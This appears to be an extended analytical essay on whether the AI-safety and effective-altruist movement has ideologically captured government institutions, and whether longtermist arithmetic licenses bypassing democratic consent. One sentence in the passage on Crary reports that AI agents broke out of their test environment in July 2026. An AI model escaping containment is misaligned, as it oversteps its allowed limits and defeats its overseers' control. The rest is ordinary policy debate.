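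This looks like capture, but the first step is hard to establish. The bank's defenders could say that freeing banks from fifty different sets of fee rules makes credit cheaper for everyone. Kwak adds that even the consequences of the financial crisis don't settle whether deregulation was a bad policy given what people knew at the time, since a reasonable gamble can turn out badly. The third step is no easier, because the regulator may simply have thought the statute meant this.

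Carpenter and Moss think that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which used to control which American airlines could enter the market, probably comes closest to satisfying all three steps, but they find the industry's part hard to prove even there. They accept that such a high standard will miss some real capture, but defend it by arguing that false diagnoses are currently far more common.

Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak if the public is still better off with the regulation than with none, and strong if the public would do better to scrap or replace it. They think weak capture is fairly common. So even if a government's AI-safety office had absorbed one group's outlook, the country might still be better off keeping it. Capture can also loosen rules, which Carpenter and Moss call "corrosive" capture, so a government that leaves AI companies alone may still be captured.

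### When the gain is a doctrine

Ideological capture happens when an institution adopts one group's worldview as its default and stops weighing rival views on their merits. Carpenter and Moss allow that activists and trade unions can capture a regulator, and they hold cultural capture to the same standard as any other kind. But they wrote the standard with firms and profits in mind, and each step is harder to apply when the group gains credibility instead of profit.

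You can measure what Citibank earns from late fees separately from what its customers lose. If a ministry comes to believe that AI might kill everybody, the AI-safety movement gains some jobs and grants, but mostly it gains agreement, and if the belief is true the public gains far more. So a critic who says that policy has moved away from the public interest seems to assume that the belief is false, which is the point in dispute. It is better to define the public interest by procedure, and say that a public institution ought to weigh the serious views that bear on its job. People who disagree completely about AI could accept that. They would still disagree about which views are serious, but they could argue about it with examples.

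For the second step, the critic has to show that the rival views dropped out, not just that there is a new priority. Imagine a ministry that used to assess AI systems for discrimination, job losses and accidents, and now assesses them only for catastrophic accidents. If it published its reasons for the change and answered the people who objected, it made a decision they dislike. If nobody there can remember why the other questions disappeared, ideological capture is a much better explanation.

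Intent is the hardest part to adapt. A bank that wants to charge customers more for nothing has an aim distinct from serving the public. But everyone who argues for a worldview wants other people to adopt it, so that intent is not evidence of capture. Open Philanthropy said in 2017 that it hoped its OpenAI grant would help it shape policy discussions, but any think tank hopes to shape them. A critic needs evidence that the group meant to keep its rivals out, or at least knew they were being kept out and was content with that. Few people would put this in writing, and most people who exclude rivals probably think they are just keeping out bad arguments.

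Capture is also hard to separate from other causes. Officials who began to worry about AI in 2023 had all seen ChatGPT, and many would have worried without anyone persuading them. Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, "completely" concedes this problem for his own theory, because regulatory decisions always have more than enough causes to explain them and nobody collects data on things like whose children go to school with lobbyists' children. Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, says the hard part of his original paper was telling cultural capture apart from "plain old ideology", in which regulators act on their own views of the world. This must be harder for AI safety than for finance, where one side's profits are on record.

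### Epistemic communities and the spread of AI-safety ideas

Governments need expert advice, and experts tend to know one another. The political scientist Peter Haas called such a network an epistemic community. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield 2020) quotes the standard definition, in which members are professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. They also share principles, beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and a policy project. The nuclear scientists and strategists who helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting anti-missile defences are a well-known example, and hardly anyone thinks they captured the American government.

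Belfield, who worked at a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, lists five conditions under which such communities tend to persuade, taken from the political scientist Mai'a Cross:

1. The issue is uncertain and prominent.
2. The community has access to decision-makers and understands them.
3. There are respected numbers to cite, and the community's aims suit the norms of existing institutions.
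4. The community gets in early, or works at a technical stage of the process.
5. It is credible, and more united than its competitors.

He was writing about AI researchers in general, including those who campaigned against autonomous weapons, but the conditions fit the AI-safety movement after 2022 at least as well. None of the five conditions requires the community to be right. Its credibility may partly reflect whether it is right, but unity and good timing don't, so a community's success with officials is only modest evidence for its views.

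Ahmed and colleagues apply the idea to AI safety in a 2024 paper in *First Monday*. Their definition is looser than Haas's because it doesn't require recognised expertise. This matters because many critics deny that anyone has expertise in human extinction by AI.

Shazeda Ahmed, the lead author, said in Overthink's podcast interview *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* that the work began in 2022, when she and four colleagues at Princeton wanted to know who did AI-safety work. They first looked at the grants of the FTX Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's philanthropic fund, and then studied how the community keeps itself going. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the result as an ethnography that included observing the forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions that members use.

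The study covers four sites, which Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, lists in its summary:

- **Career advice and web forums.** The effective altruist careers site 80,000 Hours ranks problems by how important, tractable and neglected they are, and lists jobs that might help, including jobs at AI companies and in the British government.
- **Forecasting.** Members estimate when powerful AI will arrive and how likely a disaster is.
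- **Research papers.** Many go up on the community's forums without peer review, and other members quickly build on them.
- **Prize competitions.** A prize lets a funder choose the question that strangers will work on.

Ahmed and colleagues argue that these activities reinforce each other. For example, a student may change career because of a forecast that dangerous AI is ten years away, then write papers that persuade others. The researchers also expect the community to remain in the global debate on AI because its members are spread across so many institutions.

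The paper is a good account of how a belief can spread quickly among clever people without much outside checking, but it is limited as evidence of capture. It follows ideas through the community but stops short of the officials, so it doesn't show that any government decided anything differently. It starts from one donor's grants, so it will turn up the people that donor liked. It also deliberately leaves parallel communities, such as AI ethics, for others to study. Plenty of fields have job boards, forums and prizes, so without a comparison it is hard to know whether AI safety is unusual.

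The paper also appeared in a sympathetic special issue. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) reports that the issue's editors thought the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limited what mainstream computer science could say. Ahmed is openly sceptical of the movement, but in the interview she said that most of the people she had spoken to were "very earnest", and that not all of them were effective altruists or longtermists. When people ask her whether the movement is distorting institutions such as think tanks, polling organisations and philanthropies, she says no, because it uses them as they were designed to be used. Her answer criticises the institutions, and it describes something closer to advocacy than capture.

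More recently, in UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed said that about a fifth of the people on TIME magazine's recent lists of influential figures in AI came from AI safety, and that readers might take their views for a consensus. Some readers probably do, but the movement is influential, so its members would be expected to appear on a list of influential people.

Kwak's three mechanisms give a rough idea of what to look for next. Relationships are the easiest to find. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reported that the head of safety at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI-testing body, was Paul Christiano, whose spouse was a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. It also found that researchers, funders and company staff in the San Francisco Bay Area are often friends, housemates or partners. The academic David Krueger asked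 researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual venues, and one common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. (Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, so the article is a small piece of evidence that grantees can criticise the network, although it criticises the movement's habits and not its beliefs.)

The role of status is less clear. Krueger told Transformer that until recently most academics considered this research "very fringe", and another researcher compared it to someone trying to recruit you to their religion. Officials don't usually adopt opinions from people whom academics look down on. The movement's status rose after eminent scientists such as Hinton spoke up, but officials could reasonably have been impressed by Hinton's knowledge. Kwak's theory concerns prestige that has nothing to do with the merits of an argument,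 and with experts the two are often impossible to separate.

### Advocacy and capture side by side

Policy advocacy means openly arguing for a policy to officials or the public, who remain free to refuse. It differs from ideological capture in at least five ways.

| | Policy advocacy | Ideological capture |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Everyone can see who is arguing, and for what | The group's view passes for neutral common sense |
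| Target | A decision | The staff, definitions and assumptions behind many decisions |
| Dependence | Officials can get advice elsewhere | Officials rely on the group for people, information or money |
| Treatment of rivals | Officials hear them and answer them | Officials leave them out, or dismiss them without an answer |
| Ease of reversal | A new minister or a vote can undo the policy | Undoing it means changing staff and habits |

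Treatment of rivals matters most because it is part of the definition, while the other four are only reasons to be suspicious. For example, a small ministry may depend on one group for all its AI expertise because nobody else has any, and still listen carefully to everyone who writes in.

Officials can also neglect rival groups without excluding them. In early 2011, after Congress had reformed financial regulation, the head of the American derivatives regulator estimated that more than 90% of its 475 meetings over five months had been with large institutions or corporations. Consumer groups were free to come, but they had far too few staff to keep coming month after month. An official who wants to avoid capture therefore has to seek out the groups that don't come.

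Openness is less useful than it looks, because a group can publish all its grants and arguments and officials can still stop noticing that its assumptions are assumptions. On Kwak's account, the most worrying thing about this kind of capture is how hard it is to reverse. A regulator who sides with an industry for money would switch for a better offer, but one who holds a view partly because it makes him feel sophisticated can't easily see where the view came from, so neither money nor argument will shift him.

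### Why the two charges come apart

The charge that the movement wrongly shapes consent is about how people exercise influence, while the charge of ideological capture is about the condition of the institution they influence. Either charge could be true without the other, for example in the case of a ministry considering a licence for training the most powerful AI models.

In one version, both charges are true. A foundation secretly funds a parents' group that demands the licence. The ministry's AI team all came through the same foundation's fellowships, and they quote the parents' letters and ignore the replies.

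If the parents' group is just as deceptive but the ministry consults AI companies, civil-rights lawyers and sceptical scientists, and rejects the licence, then the foundation has behaved badly but nobody has captured the ministry.

In a third version, the foundation publishes every grant and argues only in print. The ministry hires from the foundation's fellowships because the fellows know the subject. Ten years later, the ministry's team has quietly stopped inviting anyone who thinks the danger is exaggerated. The ministry has been captured, even though the foundation was honest. The bank regulators Kwak describes may have been in much the same position.

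Finally, the foundation might make its case under its own name, and the ministry might hear the objections, answer them and adopt the licence anyway. This would be neither capture nor ideological capture, but the people who lost may well allege both.

Critics and defenders often use evidence about secrecy to settle whether capture has occurred. If The Stanford Review were right that effective altruists secretly coordinated support for the July letter, that would be a reason to blame the organisers, but it wouldn't show that any official had stopped weighing the alternatives. Likewise, Coefficient Giving can't rebut a charge of capture by pointing out that it announces its grants.

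### Epidemiologists and economists

A definition of ideological capture should not cover every institution whose staff agree. Epidemiologists at a public-health agency may have trained in the same departments, and may read the same journals and share the same idea of good evidence. They don't routinely reconsider whether germs cause disease. A loose definition would count them as captured, even though their predecessors weighed and rejected the rival theories and any member of staff could explain why.

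The harder part is what experts do outside their expertise. If the agency has to advise on closing schools in an epidemic, epidemiologists can estimate how many infections this would prevent, but they have no special knowledge of how many infections a lost term of school is worth. If they treat infections as the only thing that counts, and nobody who speaks for pupils is heard, then the agency is captured on that question, even though its biology is sound.

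The legislature's instructions also matter. Kwak notes that some critics accuse environmental groups of having captured the US Environmental Protection Agency, whose staff probably do have strong views about the environment. But the agency's job is to enforce laws that Congress passed to protect the environment, so its staff could hardly be neutral about whether to protect it.

Central banks are a harder case. According to The Conversation, the US Federal Reserve needs banks to carry out its interest-rate policy and take over failing institutions, and its supervisors belong to the same "financial class" as bankers, which makes some cultural capture unavoidable. In 2005, two years before the financial crisis began, the economist Raghuram Rajan told the Federal Reserve's main policy conference that financial liberalisation was making the world's financial system less stable. The Federal Reserve's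 vice chair and a former Treasury secretary criticised him strongly, and policy didn't change.

This does not prove capture, because Rajan had a platform at the institution's own conference and two of the most senior people in the field replied to him. They may have considered his objection and been wrong, or they may have dismissed it because agreeing would have embarrassed them among their friends, which would be capture. The public record doesn't show which, and there was probably some of each. Rajan was also one of the world's most respected economists. A campaigner for indebted households making the same argument might never have been invited.

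The parallel in AI policy would be a government institute for AI safety whose staff come mostly from the AI-safety movement. If the government set it up to study catastrophic risks, its staff's interest in them is no more sinister than an epidemiologist's interest in disease. It would be a sign of capture if the rest of the government treated the institute as its authority on all AI questions, including jobs, discrimination and how much economic growth to give up for safety.

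### When "capture" just means losing

The word "capture" is popular partly because it explains away defeat. If officials agree with the AI-safety movement, critics can say that it has captured them. If officials also consult the movement's opponents, critics can say that the consultation was for show. If officials reject the movement's advice, its supporters can say that the companies had already captured them. Nothing officials do would count against the claim. In a review of Carpenter and Moss's book, Wallach observed that politicians turn social science of this kind into "rhetorical weaponry", and that the book would probably have more influence among people who never read it. The Trump administration's language about effective altruism in 2026 is an obvious test case for this worry.

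A contributor to ProMarket who thinks that agencies can resist capture admits that there are no agreed measures of it and too few qualified people who could apply them without bias. But a fair-minded critic can still say in advance what would change their mind. Several things should count against a charge of ideological capture:

- Officials hire or consult people who reject the group's view, and sometimes adopt their proposals.
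- Policy goes against the group on something it cares about.
- Officials can state the best objection to their policy and say what evidence would make them drop it.
- Governments where the group has no presence reach the same conclusion at about the same time.

The last is the most informative because it bears on cause, and people check it least. If officials keep their views after the funding ends, that shouldn't count either way, because both sincere conviction and Kwak's sticky kind of capture would have that effect.

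There is some evidence of the first kind for the United States. In *Contesting AI Safety* (2024), Wang compares what American policymakers meant by "safety". The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights used the word to cover discrimination and bias as well as other harms. California's SB 1047 was mainly about mass casualties and huge financial damage. President Biden's 2023 executive order used "safety" to cover civil rights, job disruption, biological weapons and the monitoring of model training. At the British government's AI safety summit in November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris asked whether AI wasn't "existential" for a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with faked explicit pictures.

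So rival views still had influence in Washington in 2023, at the height of the movement's public success. This is decent evidence that the movement had not captured the federal government as a whole, but weak evidence about any single office, where a dozen people might have settled on one view while the White House was still trying to satisfy all sides. Wang also thinks that phrases like "catastrophic risk" were already closing off debate by serving particular commercial and political interests.

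Kwak answers those who want proof by arguing that an influence can be real even if nobody can demonstrate it, and that other kinds of influence will go unchecked if governments guard only against bribery. He seems right, but his argument is a better reason to take precautions than to accuse anyone of capture. A ministry can recruit from more backgrounds, or pay an official to argue against its own assumptions, without first establishing that anybody has captured it.

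## The charge that longtermist reasoning leaves no room for democratic choice

Some critics think longtermism itself implies that a few people may decide for everybody else, however openly longtermists argue and whoever pays them. If so, a ministry's precautions against capture, such as disclosure and consultation, wouldn't help much, because a consistent longtermist would respect the public's choice only as long as it was correct by longtermist standards.

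### Cremer and Kemp's diagnosis

The fullest version of this charge came from inside the field. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue that the study of human extinction is vital but dominated by a single school of thought, which they call the "techno-utopian approach". Cremer was then at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at a similar centre in Cambridge. They reprinted the work as a book chapter in 2024.

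The approach combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Total utilitarianism is the view that we should maximise the total amount of well-being, whoever has it and whenever they live, so creating a happy person counts as a gain. Strong longtermism is the view that in some situations we ought to choose whatever has the best expected effects on the very far future.

Together these beliefs produce an odd idea of catastrophe. Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers anything that would permanently stop intelligent life from reaching "technological maturity". A nuclear war that killed everyone would qualify, and so would a billion years of fair and sustainable life on Earth without major technological progress. Giving two outcomes the same label doesn't make them equally bad, but Cremer and Kemp are surely right that most people wouldn't put them in the same category.

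The philosopher Toby Ord defines existential catastrophe more vaguely, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and would leave deciding what that potential is to a "Long Reflection" once humanity is safe. Cremer and Kemp think this is worse in one respect, because readers can see Bostrom's values and reject them, whereas a vague definition hides the values of whoever applies it. They also ask how anyone can tell which dangers threaten our potential before deciding what it is. Ord can answer that nearly everyone's idea of a good future requires people to be alive, but this works only for extinction.

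Cremer and Kemp's evidence that these values are unrepresentative is suggestive but limited. In one survey of philosophers, 23.6% identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their results, and total utilitarians can only be a small part of that group. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% were men. Neither survey covered the general public, and Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that nobody knows how many ordinary people would accept transhumanist ideas. It would still be surprising if most people held all three beliefs. Cremer and Kemp also say that an unrepresentative view may be true.

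Cremer and Kemp worry more about the combination of unusual values with enormous stakes, because almost any measure can look proportionate if the threat is the death of everybody. They use the name "Stomp Reflex" for governments' tendency to respond to frightening threats by taking emergency powers, which they often keep. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001, and its provisions still underpin much American surveillance. The danger of nuclear war led the United States to let the president alone order a launch, and to expand official secrecy enormously. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study that found more deaths from natural disasters where governments used more emergency provisions, even after allowing for the severity of the disaster.

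None of these cases involved longtermists. The officials who built the American nuclear command feared for their own country in their own lifetimes. The history therefore supports a worry about extreme stakes of any kind, and critics still have to argue for the link to longtermism. Cremer and Kemp compare longtermism to Marxism, which Stalin easily used to justify brutal dictatorship, though Marx never meant it that way. They don't accuse most longtermists of wanting to abuse the idea.

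### The argument in steps

Stated as strictly as possible, the charge is an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. The future may contain vastly more people than the present, and their lives count as much as ours.
2. An action that makes human extinction even slightly less likely therefore does more good than almost anything else.
3. Consent and individual rights are goods like any other, so a large enough gain can outweigh them.
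4. A small group can tell which actions reduce the risk, and the public can't or won't.
5. So that group may act without the public's consent when it thinks the stakes require it.

All longtermists accept something like the claim about future people, and strong longtermists usually accept the claim about extinction too. But a longtermist can reject the claims about rights and about who knows best, and the conclusion doesn't follow without them. Even if it did follow, critics would still have to show that people in the AI-safety movement had drawn it and acted on it.

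### How the arithmetic works

Suppose that 10^15 people (a million billion) will live in the future if humanity survives, and that some action cuts the risk of extinction by one in a billion. The expected gain is a million lives (10^15 × 10^-9 = 10^6). Suppose the action is a licensing law for AI, which would fail after an honest debate but pass if its backers misled a parliamentary committee. Misleading a committee is wrong, but few people would call it worse than a million deaths. On these numbers, the backers should mislead the committee, and perhaps they should still go ahead if passing the law meant cancelling an election.

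The gain is so large because the calculation includes so many future people. If you count only the eight billion or so people now alive, the same law saves eight expected lives, and hardly anybody would cancel an election for that. Counting 10^15 people instead multiplies the result by 125,000, but it also requires you to treat a person who never exists as a loss comparable to a death. Cremer and Kemp cite the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who thinks extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent billions of births. On her view, the law still saves close to eight expected lives.

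10^15 is a modest number by the standards of this literature. One low estimate is 10^16 people even if humanity never leaves Earth, and Bostrom has suggested that settling the galaxies could allow 10^58 happy simulated lives. In one calculation, he gave a future of 10^54 lives a 1% chance and concluded that cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point was worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. The inputs, as Cremer and Kemp report them, give a result about a trillion times larger. Perhaps Bostrom meant to be conservative. But if the argument reaches the same verdict after its answer changes a trillionfold, the numbers hardly affect the verdict.

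The calculation about the licensing law also counts the law's benefit to the far future but leaves out the harm that passing it by deceit could do. The deceit may damage the parliament that has to deal with the next danger. Nobody can measure how much the law or this damage would change the risk of extinction, but if the damage raised it by two in a billion, the deceit would save a million expected lives and lose two million.

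In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) describe a path in which human rights violations erode democracy, countries then fail to cooperate, and eventually nobody can deal with the threats to civilisation. They suspect that longtermists neglect such paths because long causal chains are harder to model than a rogue AI, though they admit that this needs empirical research.

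So on this arithmetic, longtermists should support whatever they think best protects the long-run future, whether or not that means bypassing the public. Cremer and Kemp think democracy protects it best. They cite work suggesting that diverse groups solve problems more accurately than uniform ones, and that democracies prevent famines and fight fewer wars. They also note that people often complain that citizens are too cautious about technologies like nuclear power, which suggests that voters don't ignore catastrophes. A longtermist who agrees with them has an enormous reason to defend democratic government. But a longtermist who came to see voters as the obstacle would, on the arithmetic alone, have an equally enormous reason to bypass them.

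### Worrying about AI without longtermism

Hardly anybody in AI safety bases their case on a one-in-a-billion chance. Brennan points out that people who worry about advanced AI generally expect it well before 2100, and that no significant number have reorganised their lives around a tiny probability of affecting vast numbers of digital minds. Brennan concludes that critics like Torres disagree with these people almost entirely about facts rather than philosophy.

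An action that cut the chance of extinction from 10% to 9% would save 80 million expected lives among people now alive, without counting future people. Refuting longtermism therefore would not refute the case for regulating AI, but the worry about democracy remains, because 80 million lives would also outweigh the harm of misleading a committee. Anyone who thinks the stakes are extreme faces the same temptation to mislead, including people who want AI sooner. The investor Marc Andreessen, in Brennan's summary, thinks that those who call for delay have on their hands the blood of the sick children whom AI could have saved.

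Critics often raise the problem of tiny probabilities, which philosophers call "Pascal's mugging". In Cremer and Kemp's retelling, a stranger who claims to be a wizard promises Pascal a thousand quadrillion happy days in exchange for his wallet. The chance that he is telling the truth is tiny but not zero, so Pascal would maximize expected value by handing over the wallet. Cremer and Kemp complain that longtermists usually evade the problem by saying that the risk from AI is not tiny. Brennan answers that the philosophers they criticize regard the mugging as a paradox and work on ways out of it. If the risk from AI really is high, the longtermists' usual reply is adequate for AI policy, but it leaves longtermism without a general rule for deciding which unlikely dangers to ignore.

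### Whether a big enough number can outweigh a right

Loi and colleagues object most strongly to how longtermist reasoning treats rights. They argue that once extinction enters the calculation, respect for the rights of people now alive becomes unimportant by comparison, however speculative the danger. They hold that a person's moral worth, as Kant understood it, isn't a quantity you can add up across trillions of people and set against a present duty. *The Economist* made a similar point in the leader that the *Hindustan Times* reprinted, warning that anyone with a spreadsheet and grand claims about humanity's future is close to appointing himself "a central planner".

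Many longtermists reply that they accept side-constraints, or limits on what you may do to people even for the sake of a better result. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, in the best-known defence of strong longtermism, argue that we ought to do what is best for the far future when the stakes are very high and no serious constraint stands in the way. In *The Precipice*, Ord advises against fanaticism and against acting without integrity. Someone with these views can believe that preventing extinction matters more than anything else and still think it wrong to lie to a parliament to prevent it.

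The constraint has to be fairly rigid for this to work. Many philosophers who believe in rights think that a right gives way when enough lives depend on it, as when someone breaks into a house to reach the only telephone. If the threshold for deceiving a parliament is a million lives, then in the example of 10^15 people, a one-in-a-billion change in probability is enough to reach it. A longtermist who wants to protect rights therefore needs to say that they never give way, or that they give way only to harms that are likely and close. The second answer seems more plausible, and it resembles the test courts usually apply when a government claims an emergency. But a longtermist who accepts it has to give up much of the arithmetic, at least where a right is at stake.

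Brennan's defence works even for someone who rejects constraints. Human reasoning is unreliable, so a person who concludes that a terrible act is justified is far more likely to be mistaken than right. Effective altruists call refusing to follow an argument past a certain point "getting off the crazy train", and Brennan admits that they struggle to give principled reasons for stopping at one point rather than another. *The Economist* says that moral philosophers from Aristotle to Rawls also took an intolerable conclusion as proof of a hidden mistake, so in practice the two sides are doing much the same thing. The magazine's remaining complaint, that effective altruists enjoy perverse conclusions, is about temperament and is hard to test.

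Loi and colleagues overstate their case when they say that longtermists can't treat present harms as comparably important without abandoning their core method. Large funders like Open Philanthropy have generally taken what Brennan calls a "portfolio" approach, spending some of their money on people alive today and some on the long term. Even someone who thinks the far future matters most may run out of good ways to affect it. Loi and colleagues also accept that future people matter and that we should try to leave them a decent world. They object to the longtermist calculation, so their objection doesn't apply to a longtermist who cares about the future but doesn't calculate in that way.

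### Whether a few people know best

Sankar uses his Leninist comparison to criticize the claim to superior knowledge. He sees one difference, according to Yáñez-Richards's report for the news agency EFE, which is that the old vanguard claimed to know history's inevitable course, while the new one claims to know only its probabilities. He told Fox News that predictions of AI destroying humanity have no basis in technical reality and that a "secular ideology" has taken over researchers' minds, according to Townhall's *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Says AI Doomerism Is Silicon Valley’s Science-Fiction Fantasy* (2026). *The Economist* also brought up Lenin, who believed that intellectuals who had mastered Marxism understood the workers' interests better than the workers did.

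The comparison to a vanguard party is partly fair. People who warn about AI claim to know something about the future that most voters don't, and they want to restrict what others may build, but so do climate scientists, epidemiologists and the engineers who inspect dams. Lenin's party was a vanguard in the sinister sense because it shut down the elected Constituent Assembly in 1918 after losing the vote. A better test of the AI-safety movement is therefore how it responds to losing. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an AI bill that much of the movement had supported. Many of its supporters complained, then backed a narrower bill the following year. This is only one case, but it is how people in a democracy should respond to a defeat.

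Sankar also criticizes these predictions for dating from the early 2000s, before modern AI existed. It is odd to count an early warning against the people who gave it. *The Economist*, which is unsympathetic to the doctrine, calls effective altruists' record of predicting rapid AI progress impressive, and says that many recent safety incidents resemble scenarios on their old blogs. That record is a reason to listen to them about how fast AI will progress, but not about how much risk is acceptable.

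*The Economist* raises a more specific worry than dictatorship. It says that effective altruists helped to start OpenAI and Anthropic because they believed that people who understood the dangers should control the technology, and that plenty of them in Silicon Valley trust only themselves with it. The editorial gives no evidence of how many think this. But the founding of the companies supports the charge better than anything in Russian history does, because the founders acted on their own judgement about a matter they thought concerned all of humanity. They needed no one's permission, and neither did their competitors, who mostly worried less about the dangers. Critics could reasonably blame governments as much as the founders for the lack of a requirement to get it.

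Some effective altruists have replied to Cremer and Kemp that a research field need not resemble the public. They argue that total utilitarians care far more than most people about extinction, while other moral communities care more about other things, so each may do better by its own standards if it concentrates on what it values most. They add that policymaking involves many other groups, so a view that dominates a small field won't automatically dominate a government.

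This seems right for research, since it would be strange to demand that people who study medieval law hold average opinions about it. The argument gets weaker as the consequences spread to other people. A community that pressed for worldwide surveillance couldn't defend itself by calling surveillance its speciality. The point about policymaking holds only if other groups take part, and in a captured ministry they would be missing.

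Others reply that present-day democracy is itself unrepresentative, because people not yet born have no vote. The philosopher Tyler John and MacAskill have proposed reforms including "futures assemblies", in which citizens chosen by lot would deliberate on behalf of future generations, and a separate house of the legislature with the same task. They also want governments to publish assessments of how new laws would affect future generations. Nobody can ask the unborn what they want, so these bodies would express living people's guesses, and whoever wrote their instructions would have considerable power. Still, voters could reject the reforms, and later voters could repeal them. MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, wants to pursue longtermism through elected governments and randomly chosen citizens, which is decent evidence that the doctrine doesn't require contempt for either.

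Telling people that the technology is coming anyway can also take away their choice. Loi and colleagues argue that the question then narrows from what kinds of AI we want, and who should build them, to how to align a superintelligence that will arrive regardless. Maréchal thinks mainstream discussion already assumes that society can only adapt. Cremer and Kemp found the same assumption in *The Precipice*, where Ord recommends research on aligned AI over delaying, stopping or democratically controlling AI. They reply that countries have given up technologies before, and cite the 1976 treaty against using weather modification as a weapon, which seems to have curtailed further research.

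The criticism that the movement treats advanced AI as inevitable was stronger in 2021 than it is now. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked for a pause, and according to *The Economist*, leading effective altruists now want to slow AI down. The assumption is now at least as common among people who want to win a race with China.

### Philosophy as cover for AI companies

Other critics think longtermism mostly helps the people who build AI. Alice Crary, a philosopher at the New School in New York, made this case in *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI* (2026), a talk at a public event on technology and democracy. Crary argues that longtermists present the creation of AGI as humanity's greatest philanthropic project, which lets company leaders dismiss the harms their products are already doing as small by comparison.

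Her evidence is partly historical. The usual story is that Oxford philosophers moved from global poverty to the far future. She says that longtermist ideas came before effective altruism, from the transhumanist mailing lists of the 1990s. Bostrom was on one of those lists, and she credits him with turning disreputable ideas into respectable analytic philosophy. Ord and MacAskill then wrote popular books that, she says, never mention transhumanism. (Cremer and Kemp found that transhumanist visions of settling space got plenty of admiring attention in the last chapter of Ord's. Both observations could be right, since an author can use the ideas without the word.)

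The other part of Crary's argument concerns longtermism's admirers and funders. Elon Musk called Bostrom's paper on the moral urgency of space settlement probably the most important ever written, and AI billionaires paid for the institutes where such papers appeared. Crary concludes that money can give bad ideas a foothold with the public. She wants to keep private money out of journalism, politics and education, and to protect the parts of universities that study society by historical and cultural methods.

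Crary is probably right that the funding made these ideas better known, but it is harder to believe that the ideas did much to cause the race for AGI. The companies had ordinary reasons to build it, such as profit, and Crary herself says that most AI leaders sounded like "doomers" until recently and that Trump's second term brought a shift towards accelerating AI development. If executives can drop a philosophy when the government changes, it was at most an excuse for what they already wanted to do. Such an excuse can still do harm, but another would probably have served them as well.

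Crary also doubts that language models will ever be agents, because agents can step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it. That may be a good account of human agency, but it doesn't help much in judging how dangerous these systems are. OpenAI's AI agents broke out of their test environment in July 2026, whether or not they could reflect in this way.

The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* makes a related charge, describing longtermist effective altruism as close to a "moral permission structure" in which getting rich counts as a step towards a better world. The article adds that this is in no way true of everyone in the movement, and that its humbler members often fund worthwhile projects. With that qualification, the charge is the fairly modest one that some powerful people find the doctrine convenient, as powerful people have also found Christianity, free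 trade and national security.

Gebru and Torres's TESCREAL label, from the paper that DAIR presents, groups longtermists with transhumanists, effective altruists, Yudkowsky's rationalists, extropians, cosmists and singularitarians. Extropians and cosmists look forward to posthuman minds spreading through space, and singularitarians expect superhuman intelligence fairly soon. The label connects to democracy through Torres's question, which Brennan quotes, of what could be ruled out if the end is paradise and the end justifies the means.

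In *Against TESCREALISM*, a blogger objects that you can discredit anything by grouping it arbitrarily with bad things. People do this to moderate Muslims by pointing at terrorists, and could do it to any atheist by pointing at the crimes of atheist regimes. The objection is sound against a critic who infers that someone is dangerous because they belong to a movement in the TESCREAL group. It is weaker against the claim that these movements are historically connected, since the same people did belong to several of them and read the same mailing lists.

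Brennan concedes the label can help outsiders. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely and Andreessen wants to speed it up, yet both assume AI will transform the future and that minds descended from ours should spread through space. But since two people can share these assumptions and want opposite laws, the assumptions don't determine what anyone will try to impose on the public. Brennan also objects that Torres treats everyone who accepts one idea in the bundle as accepting them all, even though many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to be posthuman.

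Critics of longtermism contradict each other about its effects. Sankar thinks effective altruists' ideas are an excuse for a few people to hold AI back, while Crary thinks longtermism is an excuse for a few people to press ahead with it. Both could be right if the ideas are flexible enough to excuse nearly anything. That would be a serious criticism, but it would also mean that you can't tell from someone's longtermism what they will do with power.

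### What longtermists have proposed and done

The clearest case of a longtermist proposing the measures that critics fear is Bostrom's 2019 paper, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. It considers the possibility that some future invention will devastate civilisation by default, for instance a weapon of mass destruction that almost anyone could make. Bostrom argued that humanity might need preventive policing and surveillance of everybody to survive such an invention. He imagined citizens wearing "freedom tags" fitted with cameras and microphones, with "freedom officers" watching the feeds and able to send in the police. Cremer and Kemp point out that the paper included a box of policy implications, so it was more than a thought experiment, and that a version for the public addressed readers who could influence policing or global governance.

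Bostrom was describing what would be necessary if the hypothesis were true, and he published it where anyone could object, as Cremer and Kemp did. No government has adopted the tags. Longtermists gave British policymakers much milder advice. *Future Proof*, a report by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, echoed Ord's recommendation of research on aligned AI. Cremer and Kemp dislike that recommendation too, but because they think it allows development of the dangerous technology to continue, not because it threatens anyone's liberty.

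Brennan reviewed the conduct Torres complains of and found people taking part in governments and the UN, raising money, advising one another on how to talk to journalists, and trying not to put people off. All social movements do these things. Some of them may be objectionable in a particular case, for example if a group hides who funds it, but that objection would not depend on how many people will live in the future.

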